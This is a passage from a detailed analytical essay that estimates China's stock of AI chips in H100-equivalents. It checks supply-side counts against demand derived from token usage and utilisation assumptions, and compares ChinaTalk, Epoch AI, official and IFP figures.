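An independent test shows that DeepSeek's figures are achievable. SGLang Team's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes how open-source developers tried to match DeepSeek's system on 96 H100s. Like DeepSeek, they used separate groups of servers for reading input and writing output. A server with eight H100s read 52,300 tokens per second or wrote 22,300. With DeepSeek's mix of input and output, that comes to about 18 million tokens per GPU-hour, even if none of the input comes from a cache. However, the test used inputs of 2,000 tokens, and longer inputs take more work per token.

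DeepSeek's rate was high because of its models' design and its heavy traffic. V3 and R1 consist of many specialised parts, called experts, and use only eight of 256 per layer for each token. This saves computation, but only a provider with very many simultaneous requests can keep all the experts busy. DeepSeek had enough requests to do this, but a smaller company running the same model might not.

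DeepSeek also served its users slowly, at 20 to 22 tokens per second each. A chip produces more text in total when it works on many requests at once, but each user then waits longer. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · 每美元性能* compares the cost of running R1 on two Nvidia chips at different speeds. Dividing each chip's hourly cost by its cost per million tokens gives its output:

| Speed for each user, tokens per second | H100, output tokens per hour | B300, output tokens per hour |
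|---|---|---|
| 38 | 1.0 million | 14.6 million |
| 68 | 0.3 million | 4.3 million |
| 99 | 0.1 million | 1.7 million |

Corvino's rate of 0.8 million is therefore sensible for an H100 generating output for users at nearly twice DeepSeek's speed, but poor for a national count that includes all input tokens. The B300 counts as roughly 2.3 to 2.5 H100s, but at 38 tokens per second it generates about 15 times as much output as an H100. A country's tokens per H100e therefore also depend on its mix of chips.

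Speeds have risen since DeepSeek published its figures. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, measured an average of 78 tokens per second for Chinese models in August 2026, compared with 38 in 2025, according to 金融界's *国内Token日均消耗量2026年6月约500万亿，为2025年12月近4倍* (2026). On the same hardware and model, the higher speed would considerably reduce the tokens produced per chip-hour, while smaller models, better software and more caching would increase them. Nobody has published a national average for tokens per chip-hour, so the token count can no longer refute Corvino's inference total, nor can it confirm it.

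Replacing the 0.8 million with DeepSeek's rate also creates a new problem for Corvino. He used 0.8 million to convert OpenAI's tokens into chips, and at that rate his 50,000 H100e for Chinese businesses would process just under a trillion tokens a day. At DeepSeek's rate, the same tokens would need only about 2,200 H100e. The entry would stay at 50,000 only if Chinese businesses used about 21 trillion tokens a day. That is quite possible, since it would be 15% of the official count, but it is not the figure Corvino derived from OpenAI's disclosures. His total for inference may be about right because he assumed too few tokens and too many chips per token.

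### Newer token counts

Chinese officials have reported that the country's daily token use rose from about 100 billion at the start of 2024 to just over 1 trillion a year later and 100 trillion by the end of 2025 (人民网, *日均词元调用量增长超千倍 我国智能经济增长态势强劲*, 2026; Cheng and Hu, *Surging artificial intelligence data usage reshaping economy*, 2026).

Two state institutes give very different figures for China's daily token use in June 2026. CAICT reported about 500 trillion tokens, nearly four times its December figure. CCID, a research institute of the industry ministry, reported more than 175 trillion, according to IT之家's *工信部赛迪研究院：我国人工智能推理数据量首超训练数据量，截至6月日均词元调用量超175万亿* (2026).

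| Date and source | Tokens per day | H100e at 0.8 million tokens an hour | H100e at DeepSeek's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025, officials | 100 trillion | 5.2 million | 234,000 |
| March 2026, National Data Administration | 140 trillion | 7.3 million | 327,000 |
| June 2026, CCID | 175 trillion | 9.1 million | 409,000 |
| June 2026, CAICT | 500 trillion | 26.0 million | 1,170,000 |

The 26 million in the last row is more than all the AI compute the leading chip designers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025, so if CAICT's count is even roughly right, 0.8 million tokens an hour cannot be the average rate in China.

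The higher June count is now more common. 第一财经's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026), a 17 November news item, still gives "over 500 trillion" as the latest figure. But a presentation at the World Internet Conference that month used the 140 trillion from March, as 人民网 reported. The lower June figure fits the March count much better, since it implies 25% growth in three months, while the higher one implies that use more than tripled. The institutes may be counting different things.

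The whole series is open to doubt. *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, a newsletter article from Shanghai University of Finance and Economics (SUFE), tried to trace the 140 trillion figure and found that the volumes of China's large cloud platforms add up to far less. The gap could come from use inside companies, which the platforms do not report, or from double counting. For comparison, the article puts OpenAI's use at about 8.6 trillion tokens a day in October 2025 and use of Google's Gemini through its API at about 14 trillion late that year.

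The early official figures look too low. DeepSeek alone processed 776 billion tokens on one day in February 2025, about three quarters of the official daily total for the whole country at the start of that year. DeepSeek had grown quickly since then, but officials may also have missed many services at first. If they did, some of the hundredfold growth in 2025 came from counting more services.

### Scenarios for the end of 2026

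Corvino assumed that global token use grows about fivefold a year and worked out what different growth rates would mean for China by the end of 2026. He multiplied the inference chips by 2, 5 or 10 and kept the training pool and the 20% unchanged:

| Growth in inference | Inference chips, H100e | With training, H100e | Total ÷ 0.20, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 862,000 | 990,000 | 5 million |
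| 5-fold | 2,155,000 | 2,283,000 | 11 million |
| 10-fold | 4,310,000 | 4,438,000 | 22 million |

These totals are the number of chips such demand would require under his assumptions, not a forecast of how many China will have. Corvino thinks the highest total will probably not be reached by the end of 2026. Even the fivefold case would require China to add more than 8 million H100e to Zakaria's 2.85 million in a year, over nine times what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

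CAICT's June count of 500 trillion tokens a day would already put demand in the fivefold case. At DeepSeek's rate, processing that many tokens takes about 1.17 million H100e, and five times Corvino's 237,000 is 1.19 million. CCID's count implies less than a doubling. The token figures therefore don't show which scenario is closest, even before allowing for changes in how many tokens a chip can process.

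More tokens need not mean proportionally more computation. TechNode notes that AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, repeatedly search for information and reread their context. Each rereading adds to the token count, but much of the reread text can come from a cache, which reduces the computation needed. A ChinaTalk reader argued that agents still need far more compute per task than a chatbot answering one question, and suggested counting how many agents can work at once instead of how many tokens they use. Both points can be true, since a long task may need a lot of compute in total even if most of its tokens need little.

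Better software can also make up for some of the missing chips. According to 第一财经, a Chinese system called Mooncake divides reading and writing between separate groups of chips and lets the same hardware serve 75% more requests. If all providers gained that much, fivefold demand would need 2.9 times as many inference chips, and Corvino's total would be 6.8 million instead of 11 million. The real gain would be smaller, because companies such as DeepSeek already divided the work this way in early 2025.

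When neither new chips nor better software can meet demand, customers have to wait, pay more or use less. CAICT found that the average price of Chinese model services, measured on a scale that makes different models comparable, rose from 6.80 yuan in the second half of 2025 to 13.46 yuan in 2026. The end of a two-year price war explains part of the rise, so the rise is only indirect evidence of a shortage.

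## What does the agreement between the two estimates prove?

ChinaTalk presents the match between its two totals as a reason to take both more seriously. Zakaria and Corvino worked separately and used different methods, yet their totals differ by only 2%. Zakaria writes that the convergence "suggests we may be on the right track". Corvino is more cautious, offering his estimate as a cross-check on the supply count but adding that both could be "wrong in ways that happen to equalize".

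A match is some reason to trust both estimates, because two methods with unrelated errors seldom produce the same wrong number. How much it proves depends on how precise the methods are. Suppose the published ranges, 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e for supply and 1.9 to 5.6 million for demand, are both 90% intervals on a logarithmic scale. (Corvino attaches no probability to his.) Two unbiased methods with ranges that wide would typically differ by about 35%, and would come within 2% of each other less than one time in 25. The closeness of the totals is therefore luck even if both methods are sound, and a gap of 30% would have been almost as encouraging.

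On the same assumptions, a match this close is about three times as likely when neither method is biased as when one is wrong by a factor of two. That would be modest evidence for both methods, provided the demand estimate was a real test of the supply estimate.

### The 20% step

Corvino's last step divides 558,000 H100e, the least that China needs to have installed, by whole-fleet utilisation. The result depends heavily on that share:

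| Whole-fleet utilisation | Implied total, H100e |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million |
| 15% | 3.7 million |
| 20% | 2.8 million |
| 25% | 2.2 million |
| 30% | 1.9 million |
| 40% | 1.4 million |

Corvino calls this sensitivity "dire" and says that each percentage point moves the total by roughly 186,000 H100e. That figure is an average over the range from 10% to 30%. A point moves the total by about 140,000 H100e near 20%, and by about 500,000 between 10% and 11%.

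Corvino considered shares from 10% to 30% plausible, and any share from 12% to 31% gives a total inside the interval of Zakaria's supply count. The cross-check therefore had little chance of failing. It is an equally weak check on the workloads, because Corvino could have reproduced Zakaria's total from any installed base between 285,000 and 850,000 H100e by choosing a share between 10% and 30%.

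Corvino's 20% is the midpoint of his range, and nothing suggests that he picked it to make the two estimates match. But he had no measurement to support it, and the estimates would not have agreed if the midpoint had been different.

### Does the calculation allow for idle time twice?

Corvino defines whole-fleet utilisation as the share of all the chips China has bought, installed or not, that are in use. Suppose a company has bought 100 chips, installed 40 of them, and is using 20. Its whole-fleet utilisation is 20%. Dividing the 20 chips in use by 20% correctly gives 100, but dividing the 40 installed chips by 20% gives 200, which is too high because the installed chips already include some that are idle.

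Corvino's 558,000 corresponds to the 40 installed chips, since it already allows for idle time through the 55% for inference and the four months a year for training. The quantity that matches his definition is the load running at an average moment. For inference, that is his 237,000 H100e. For training, it is his annual budget spread over all the hours of the year:

298 million H100e-hours ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 34,000 H100e

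(237,000 + 34,000) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 1.36 million H100e

Corvino does not make this calculation, but all its inputs are his. The result is less than half his published total. If China had 2.8 million H100e and 271,000 were at work, utilisation across the whole fleet would be just under 10%, half the value he says he used.

His calculation does hold if the 20% means something else, namely the share of acquired chips that companies have put into service at all. In the example above, that share is 40%, and 40 ÷ 0.40 correctly gives 100. The two meanings lead to very different totals:

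| Meaning of the share | H100e to divide | At 10% | At 20% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips at work at a given moment | 271,000 | 2.7 million | 1.4 million | 0.9 million |
| Chips in service at all | 558,000 | 5.6 million | 2.8 million | 1.9 million |

If only 20% of the chips were in service, about 2.2 million H100e would be in transit, in storage or in unfinished data centres. Some delay is normal, but Epoch AI's assumption of three months for installation puts about 80% of the world's AI chips in operation at the end of 2025. If China had 80% of its chips in service, Corvino's installed base would imply a total of 700,000 H100e, and at 50% it would imply 1.1 million. Supporting a share as low as 20% would require evidence of an enormous stockpile, and Corvino gives none.

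The reasons he gives mix the two meanings. Chips in transit and clusters still starting up are not yet in service. Training chips that sit idle between runs are in service, and the four-month assumption already covers them. Reserve capacity could belong to either group, since his 55% for inference also allows for spare chips.

### Idle chips alongside a shortage

Reports of idle Chinese AI centres go back to early 2024. ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* summarises two Chinese magazine articles from November of that year. By one estimate, customers used 560 million of the 1.7 billion card-hours that AI computing centres supplied in the first half of 2024. A card-hour is one AI chip available for one hour. Local governments and companies had bought chips without the expertise to run them or enough customers nearby. Many firms that began developing large models in 2023 had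 also given up, and use of finished models had not yet grown enough to make up for the lost training. Some experts expected this gap to last until mid-2025.

The most striking usage figures from those years don't reliably show how much AI chips as a whole were used. Chinese news outlets reported that up to 80% of newly built computing capacity was unused, according to AIwire (2025). Pan's *Tech war* gives a usage rate below 5%, but that figure is for the central processors of privately held servers. Corvino doesn't say which reports his range of 10% to 30% is based on.

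Newer figures are higher than his 20%. Two 2026 articles on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *全国500座智算中心* and *警惕算力泡沫*, bring several of them together:

| Origin of the figure | Share in use | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| CAICT, for 2025 | 36.8% | Card-hours used, out of 3.8 billion supplied |
| Inspur, a server maker | About 30% | Average use of AI computing centres |
| Zhang Jin of Tencent Cloud | Below 30% | Load multiplied by efficiency |
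| Leading computing platforms | 90% to 95% | Use of their computing power |

CAICT's figure seems to cover only a small part of the fleet, although it looks like the best match for whole-fleet utilisation. About 434,000 chips running all year could supply its 3.8 billion card-hours. Zakaria counts ten times as many, 4.4 million chips that China had bought legally or made itself by the end of 2025. CAICT's total probably leaves out most of the chips that large internet companies keep for their own use.

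Zhang estimates that chips run at 60% of their rated speed and that their load averages 50% of capacity, and he multiplies the two to get 30%. Only the 50% describes how busy the chips are. It is close to the 55% that Corvino had already applied to inference, so it cannot justify a further division by 20%.

Some utilisation rates describe buildings rather than chips. 观察者网's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (2026) distinguishes five kinds of utilisation, from the share of racks that contain equipment to the share of computing power that earns money. It describes a centre in western China where operators had filled fewer than half the racks and used less than 30% of the installed servers' capacity. Multiplying the two gives less than 15%, but an empty rack contains no chips, so only the 30% is relevant to Zakaria's count. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, report high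 vacancy rates alongside a shortage of AI capacity, and those vacancies could also be mistaken for idle chips. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough* gives rates of 20% to 30% for some data centres in western China, against an official goal of more than 60%, but doesn't separate AI chips from other equipment.

By early 2026, Chinese developers were complaining of a shortage of computing power. In February, Moonshot reported an acute lack of computing resources and appealed for more providers, according to MLex's *Chinese AI startup Moonshot eyes domestic chips as computing shortage deepens* (2026). Its competitor Zhipu called for help the same month, according to Lv and Zhang's *Chinese AI Startups MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot Face Distillation Accusations*. Later in April, after ChinaTalk had published its estimates, Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration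 Services* (2026) described major developers and cloud companies slowing their services, rationing access and raising prices. Moonshot had to combine capacity from several cloud providers while it developed Kimi K3, according to Semafor's *Chinese tech grapples with compute shortage*. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, written after a ten-day tour of Chinese AI companies, also concluded that shortages were holding them back.

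These complaints are compatible with the reports of idle chips. "Surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time," a Shanghai data-centre executive, Zheng Zheng, said in Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026). Idle chips may be the wrong model, too far from customers, or free only at night. In *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, Liang (2026) also blames incompatible software and poor scheduling. Local officials also have little reason to stop building. Huxiu reports that their superiors judge them by investment and installed capacity, while companies care about the cost of useful work.

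Corvino's 20% depends on how much of China's compute the idle chips represent. According to an October opinion piece in 第一财经, centres with Nvidia and Huawei Ascend chips were running almost at full load, while most centres with smaller brands stood idle. In Zakaria's count, the smaller Chinese brands account for about 204,000 of the 1.82 million H100e in China, or 11%. If all of those were idle and the rest were in use 55% of the time, about 890,000 H100e would be in use, nearly half of China's domestic compute and more than three times the load in Corvino's estimate.

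"Full load" may be an exaggeration, or it may mean only that customers have reserved the chips. The same piece puts server utilisation at 25% to 40% in clusters of 10,000 chips or more. In 2024, some of the emptiest centres belonged to state telecom companies and local governments that had installed Chinese chips, including Huawei's. CAICT still reported in its November 2025 study of AI infrastructure that use varied widely and that centres built by local governments or state companies needed improvement.

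This evidence favours a utilisation rate above 20%, though none of it measures the whole fleet. Using CAICT's 36.8% would reduce Corvino's total to 1.5 million H100e, or to 740,000 if he divided only the running load by it. With a higher rate, his total could still agree with Zakaria's count if he had also underestimated the workloads, and the earlier comparison with DeepSeek's serving data shows how uncertain those are. Underestimating the workloads would lower the total, while underestimating the utilisation rate would raise it. Corvino warned about this kind of cancellation.

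### Chips at home and chips abroad

Zakaria's total includes 1,026,000 H100e that Chinese organisations rent in other countries. Corvino describes his result in ChinaTalk as the "implied total Chinese AI chip stock", and his 20% is a share of purchased chips. If he means chips that China owns, the figure to compare with his is Zakaria's in-country total of 1.82 million. The choice of supply total and the meaning of the 20% together give four possible comparisons:

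| Demand estimate | Against 2.85 million, with rented chips | Against 1.82 million, in China only |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 million, as published | 2% lower | 53% higher |
| 1.36 million, from the running load | 52% lower | 26% lower |

Only the published combination gives a close match. The 26% gap would still be respectable for estimates this rough, but the in-country comparison is also flawed, because Corvino counted Chinese companies' workloads wherever they ran, and some of these companies appear to train their best models in Southeast Asia. He hopes his total can help researchers infer how much compute Chinese companies rent from Western cloud providers, which makes sense only if the total includes work on rented chips.

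If it does, the two estimates cover roughly the same compute but disagree about how much of it there is. Zakaria's estimate for rented chips alone is nearly twice the 558,000 H100e that Corvino thinks Chinese AI needs to have installed at home and abroad. King's lower bound for rentals, 670,000, is also higher than Corvino's figure. Companies have little reason to pay for rented chips they don't use, so most of this compute should be in use. Either Zakaria included capacity that was still under construction or used by other customers, or Corvino's workload estimates are much too low. Dividing by 20% hides the conflict because it raises the demand total to match the supply total.

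Zakaria could also have counted some chips twice. Epoch AI cautions that some chips in the alleged smuggling cases may never have arrived in China. If Chinese companies rented those chips in Southeast Asia instead, Zakaria might have included them under both smuggling and remote access.

### How wide should the supply range be?

Agreement with the demand estimate would be more impressive if the supply range were narrower. Zakaria added the lower bounds of his four components to get the bottom of the range, 1.8 million H100e, and their upper bounds to get the top, 4.8 million. The total would normally be as low as 1.8 million only if all four components were near the bottom of their intervals. If their errors are independent, the chance that all four are below their 5th percentiles is 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000.

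For independent errors, the usual approximation is to square each component's distance from its central value, add the squares and take the square root. Large errors then dominate, and small ones hardly matter:

| Component | Central value, H100e | Distance to lower bound | Distance to upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally | 463,000 | 68,000 | 107,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 258,500 | 893,000 |
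| Made in China | 904,000 | 344,000 | 196,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 426,000 | 774,000 |
| Simple sum | 2,845,000 | 1,096,500 | 1,970,000 |
| Root of summed squares | 2,845,000 | 609,000 | 1,203,000 |

The range in the last row, about 2.2 to 4.0 million H100e, is approximate because the component intervals are lopsided and the four medians don't add up exactly to the median of the total. Zakaria also built the smuggling interval by adding the bounds for 2024 and 2025. Treating those two years as independent too would narrow the total range slightly, to 2.3 to 3.9 million.

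Shared errors would widen the range again. Zakaria's figures for smuggled and rented chips both depend on how much journalists have uncovered, so if reporters missed a great deal, both are too low. A correlation of 0.5 between those two errors would give a range of 2.2 to 4.3 million. If all four errors were perfectly correlated, the range would return to Zakaria's 1.8 to 4.8 million. Some errors could instead offset each other. For example, if chips he counted as smuggled were really available for rent in Malaysia, his smuggled figure would be too high and his rented figure perhaps too low.

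The calculation also assumes that each component's interval is correct. If journalists had found only a quarter of all rented compute, King's known rentals would imply an upper bound of 2.7 million for that component instead of 1.8 million. The upper end of the total would then return to 4.8 million, even with independent errors.

### How much weight can the agreement bear?

Corvino's estimate would still agree with Zakaria's narrower range of 2.2 to 4.0 million for any whole-fleet utilisation between 14% and 25%. His published total falls within that range, but only because he used a share that he did not measure and a method that may correct for idle time twice. The 1.36 million calculated from the running load falls outside both the narrower range and Zakaria's original one.

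The demand estimate is more useful as a check on the order of magnitude. Corvino's workloads would need about 560,000 H100e if every chip were in service, and would imply a total of 5.6 million if only a tenth were. If his workloads are roughly right, a total of 100,000 or 20 million looks unlikely, but 1.5 million and 3 million would both fit. The case for 2.8 million therefore depends on Zakaria's chip count, and Corvino's matching total does not justify a narrower range than Zakaria gave.

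## How does the figure compare with other counts?

Zakaria estimates that Chinese organisations could use about 2.85 million H100e at the end of 2025, including 1.82 million in China. Other published counts for 2025 and 2026 range from 1.1 million to 4.6 million. Much of the spread comes from differences in date and scope. Epoch AI sorts the world's AI chips by owner. Chinese officials add up the capacity of data centres in China. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, counts all the compute Chinese companies can use, as ChinaTalk does.

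| Estimate | Date | As published | Scope | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | End of 2025 | Just over 5% of world compute | Bought legally or made by Huawei | 1.1 million |
| National Data Administration | End of 2025 | 1,590 exaflops | In China | 1.61 million |
| ChinaTalk | End of 2025 | H100e | In China | 1.82 million |
| ChinaTalk | End of 2025 | H100e | In China or rented abroad | 2.85 million |
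| Industry ministry | June 2026 | 2,185 exaflops | In China | 2.21 million |
| Industry ministry | September 2026 | 2,592 exaflops | In China | 2.62 million |
| IFP | October 2026 | H100e | In China or rented abroad | 4.6 million |
| IFP | Forecast for 2027 | H100e | In China or rented abroad | 8.8 million |

Epoch AI's share is a percentage of the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide. The official figures are in exaflops, each of which is 10^18 operations per second, or 1,000 petaflops. Nvidia rates the H100 at 0.989 petaflops for 16-bit numbers, so for the end of 2025:

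1,590,000 petaflops ÷ 0.989 ≈ 1.61 million H100e

This conversion uses 16-bit speeds instead of the 8-bit speeds behind ChinaTalk's unit, which makes little difference for most chips.

### What Epoch AI's 5% leaves out

Epoch AI published its ownership data on 6 April 2026. Its figure for China covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips sold to customers on the mainland. It leaves out smuggled chips, rented chips and the output of smaller Chinese makers. Adding the missing in-country chips allows a comparison with ChinaTalk:

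| Chips in China | Epoch AI, H100e | ChinaTalk, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, bought legally | 400,000 | 441,000 |
| AMD, bought legally | 22,000 | 22,000 |
| Huawei | 701,000 | 701,000 |
| Smuggled | 660,000 | 452,000 |
| Smaller Chinese makers | 204,000 | 204,000 |
| Total | 1,987,000 | 1,820,000 |

In the Epoch AI column, the figures for AMD and smaller makers are ChinaTalk's, and the Huawei figure is ChinaTalk's sum of Epoch AI's quarterly entries. With these additions, the two totals differ by only 9%, and the only large difference is in smuggling. The similar totals don't independently confirm each other, because Zakaria took most of his data on legal sales and Huawei from Epoch AI.

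The shared data also has weaknesses. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese customers bought between 10% and 20% of all Nvidia A100s before the 2022 controls. It inferred the A800 and H800 figures from Nvidia's total sales to China, because Nvidia doesn't seem to have published separate revenue for those chips. These two chips contribute about 155,000 H100e to both columns, so an error in Epoch AI's count of them would also appear in ChinaTalk's.

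According to Epoch AI, China's share of the world's AI compute has fallen, even though the country has kept adding chips. In 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's largest supplier of compute, at least by the chips' rated speeds and excluding smuggled chips.

### Official exaflops

Chinese officials publish a figure for "intelligent computing power", the capacity of AI chips as opposed to ordinary processors. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) reports that the National Data Administration put it at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025, the second largest in the world. Huanqiu's *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the same announcement, specifies that the figure is for calculations with 16-bit numbers (FP16).

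The industry ministry publishes newer totals. Its figure for the end of June 2026 was 2,185 exaflops, again at 16 bits, according to 周 and 唐's *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (2026). Its figure for the end of September was 2,592 exaflops, 146% more than a year earlier, according to 周 and 赵's *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (2026). That announcement did not restate the precision, but the ministry is unlikely to have changed the unit within three months. The ministry was still using the September figure in late November, according to Yicai's *工信部：截至9月底，我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS，同比增长146%* (2026).

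Older official totals are not always comparable. The National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) puts all of China's computing power at the end of 2024, including ordinary processors, at 280 exaflops, measured at 32-bit precision. For the same year, IDC and the server maker Inspur counted 725 exaflops for AI computing alone, according to the Chinese journalist 谷. AI computing is only part of the total, so the two figures must use different precisions. Most of the apparent growth from 280 exaflops to the 1,590 of a year later comes from the change in precision.

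Comparisons with the Top500 list of supercomputers are misleading for a similar reason. The list ranks single machines by how fast they solve a large set of equations with 64-bit numbers, and an H100's peak speed at 64 bits is only about a fifteenth of its 16-bit speed. The list also uses measured performance, while the official totals add up the rated speeds of chips in many data centres. Dividing China's total by the speed of a leading supercomputer therefore gives a large number with little meaning.

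### Can the official totals check ChinaTalk's?

The official count for the end of 2025 is 12% below Zakaria's in-country total. This looks like better evidence than Epoch AI's data, because officials presumably count capacity in data centres instead of deriving it from Nvidia's accounts. But the official figures don't form a smooth series:

| Date | Agency | Exaflops | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Industry ministry | 788 | 800,000 |
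| September 2025 | Industry ministry, from its growth rate | 1,054 | 1.07 million |
| December 2025 | National Data Administration | 1,590 | 1.61 million |
| June 2026 | Industry ministry | 2,185 | 2.21 million |
| July 2026 | Planning commission | 2,450 | 2.48 million |
| September 2026 | Industry ministry | 2,592 | 2.62 million |

The June 2025 figure comes from Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会:截至今年6月底智能算力规模达788EFLOPS* (2025), and the July 2026 figure from ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026). Taken literally, the figures imply that China's AI compute grew by half in the last three months of 2025, by 12% in July 2026, and by only 6% in August and September together. Both jumps appear where the series switches from the ministry to another agency, so the agencies probably count somewhat different things.

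Assuming steady growth between September 2025 and June 2026, the ministry's figures alone imply about 1,340 exaflops at the end of 2025, or 1.36 million H100e. That is a quarter below Zakaria's in-country total and almost exactly equal to his 1.37 million for legal purchases and Chinese production without smuggling. The ministry's figure may be lower because data centres do not report smuggled chips to the government, or because officials leave out chips awaiting installation. The match with Zakaria's total without smuggling could also be a coincidence, especially as officials may count graphics cards that he omitted.

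Changes in coverage may also account for some of the growth. The official total rose by about 810,000 H100e between June and December 2025. Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei's output and for smuggling come to only about 1 million for all of 2025, and Nvidia's legal sales had mostly stopped by the summer. Data centres may have been installing chips they had bought earlier. 周 and 唐 say the ministry has also set up automated national monitoring of computing capacity. This could add existing data centres to the count.

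The official increase for the first half of 2026 fits other evidence better. The official total rose by 595 exaflops, or about 600,000 H100e. IDC's shipment figures for those six months come to about 336,000 H100e for Huawei, 102,000 to 339,000 for Nvidia, depending on the chip models, and 67,000 for T-Head, Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon at Zakaria's conversion factors. Together they come to between 505,000 and 742,000 H100e, with the official increase near the middle. This comparison leaves out smuggled chips, the remaining Chinese makers and installation delays. Still, the sales data and the government count do not obviously depend on each other, unlike the ChinaTalk and Epoch AI figures.

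IDC's forecasting record is less reassuring. According to 谷, IDC in early 2025 expected 1,037 exaflops for that year, but the National Data Administration's eventual figure was 53% higher.

China's industry ministry has set a 2030 target of 9,800 exaflops, or 9.9 million H100e, according to ServerNews. To reach it by the end of 2030, China would need to grow its AI compute by about 37% a year from September 2026, a quarter of the latest annual rate of 146%. If growth continued at the latest rate, China would pass the target in early 2028.

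### The Institute for Progress forecast

The highest count of current compute comes from IFP. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported in October that IFP put China's compute at 4.6 million H100e and expected 8.8 million in 2027. The total covers the same four categories as Zakaria's. Subtracting the rented compute gives IFP's figure for China itself:

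| | 2026, H100e | 2027, H100e | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1.0 million | 2.8 million | 180% |
| In China | 3.6 million | 6.0 million | 67% |
| Total | 4.6 million | 8.8 million | 91% |

The 2.8 million in IFP's forecast matches ChinaTalk's figure by coincidence. IFP's figure covers only rented compute at the end of 2027, while ChinaTalk's covers all the compute China could use two years earlier.

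IFP expects American-designed chips to provide about 65% of the 2027 total, or 5.7 million H100e. If all the rented chips are American, that leaves 2.9 million H100e of American chips in China and 3.1 million of Chinese ones. Zakaria counted 904,000 H100e of Chinese chips at the end of 2025, so Chinese makers would have to add 2.2 million in two years to reach IFP's number. Epoch AI expects 880,000 from Huawei alone in 2026, so the number is ambitious but possible.

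The forecast for rented compute is more doubtful because IFP made it before BIS issued its November rule on foreign data centres. If the rule kept rentals at 1 million H100e and nothing else changed, the 2027 total would be 7.0 million. Even the original forecast of 8.8 million is less than the 11 million that Corvino calculates China would need by the end of 2026 if demand grows fivefold.

IFP's 2026 figure for rented compute is almost the same as Zakaria's 1,026,000 for the end of 2025, even though operators were adding capacity in Southeast Asia for Chinese customers during 2026. If rentals grew, one of the two estimates must be wrong. Zakaria may have included clusters that were not yet running, or IFP may have missed some of the new ones.

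### New chips or a different method?

IFP's estimate of 4.6 million H100e is 1.75 million higher than ChinaTalk's 2.85 million. Their figures for rented compute are nearly equal, so almost all of the difference is in compute within China, where IFP's total is about twice ChinaTalk's. Some of the difference must be new chips, because IFP's report came ten months after the end of 2025.

Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS study of smuggling, forecast how much compute China would acquire in 2026. His central estimate was 320,000 B300-equivalents (B300e), with a 90% interval from 150,000 to 600,000. The B300 is a newer Nvidia chip than the H100, and one B300e is roughly 2.4 H100e, so his central estimate is about 770,000 H100e. He left out rented chips because renting does not change who owns them.

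Grunewald's total may turn out to be more accurate than his estimates for each source. He expected legally imported H200s to supply about 60% of the new compute, or 460,000 H100e, but most of the licensed H200s were still in Hong Kong in November. He expected about 25% to come from Huawei, or 190,000 H100e. Huawei's shipments in the first half of the year were already about 336,000. He expected the rest to come from smuggling and from Ascends that manufacturers outside China made illegally through intermediaries.

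A second way to estimate the additions is to use the official totals, which rose by about 1.01 million H100e from December 2025 to September 2026. A third is to add up suppliers for the whole of 2026: Epoch AI's 880,000 for Huawei, 135,000 for the four smaller makers at their first-half pace, 102,000 to 339,000 for the Nvidia chips that IDC recorded by June, and 312,000 to 480,000 for smuggling if it continued at the 2025 rate. Adding each result to Zakaria's count gives:

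| Basis for additions in 2026 | New chips, H100e | Total in China | Total with 1.03 million rented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald's forecast | 770,000 | 2.6 million | 3.6 million |
| Official figures to September | 1.01 million | 2.8 million | 3.9 million |
| Sum of suppliers | 1.4 to 1.8 million | 3.2 to 3.7 million | 4.3 to 4.7 million |

New chips explain 44% of the rise according to Grunewald's forecast, 58% according to the official figures and between 80% and all of it according to the sum of suppliers. The last estimate is the highest because it covers the full year and assumes that Huawei meets Epoch AI's forecast and that smuggling did not slow. It may also count some Nvidia chips twice, once in IDC's figures and again in the smuggling estimate.

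A high estimate of Huawei's production probably does not explain IFP's 4.6 million. The Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, quotes an earlier IFP estimate that Huawei would make only 62,000 to 160,000 B300e in 2026, or 150,000 to 380,000 H100e. That is less than half of Epoch AI's 880,000. Huawei's shipments in the first six months nearly match the top of IFP's range, so the estimate now looks too low, unless IFP rates the Ascends with slower memory much lower than Epoch AI does. Using IFP's estimate in place of Epoch AI's would cut the sum of suppliers to between 0.7 and 1.3 million H100e. At least 400,000 of the rise would then have to come from elsewhere, such as the H200s in Hong Kong or a higher estimate of smuggling.

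New evidence does point towards more smuggling. SemiAnalysis wrote in December that its data showed more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, in Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*. The number of chips depends on the model and on what the power figure includes. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 and its share of the surrounding computer equipment draw 1,472 watts, and a B200 with its share 2,080 watts:

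1.5 billion watts ÷ 1,472 ≈ 1.0 million H100s, or 1.0 million H100e

1.5 billion watts ÷ 2,080 ≈ 720,000 B200s, or 1.8 million H100e

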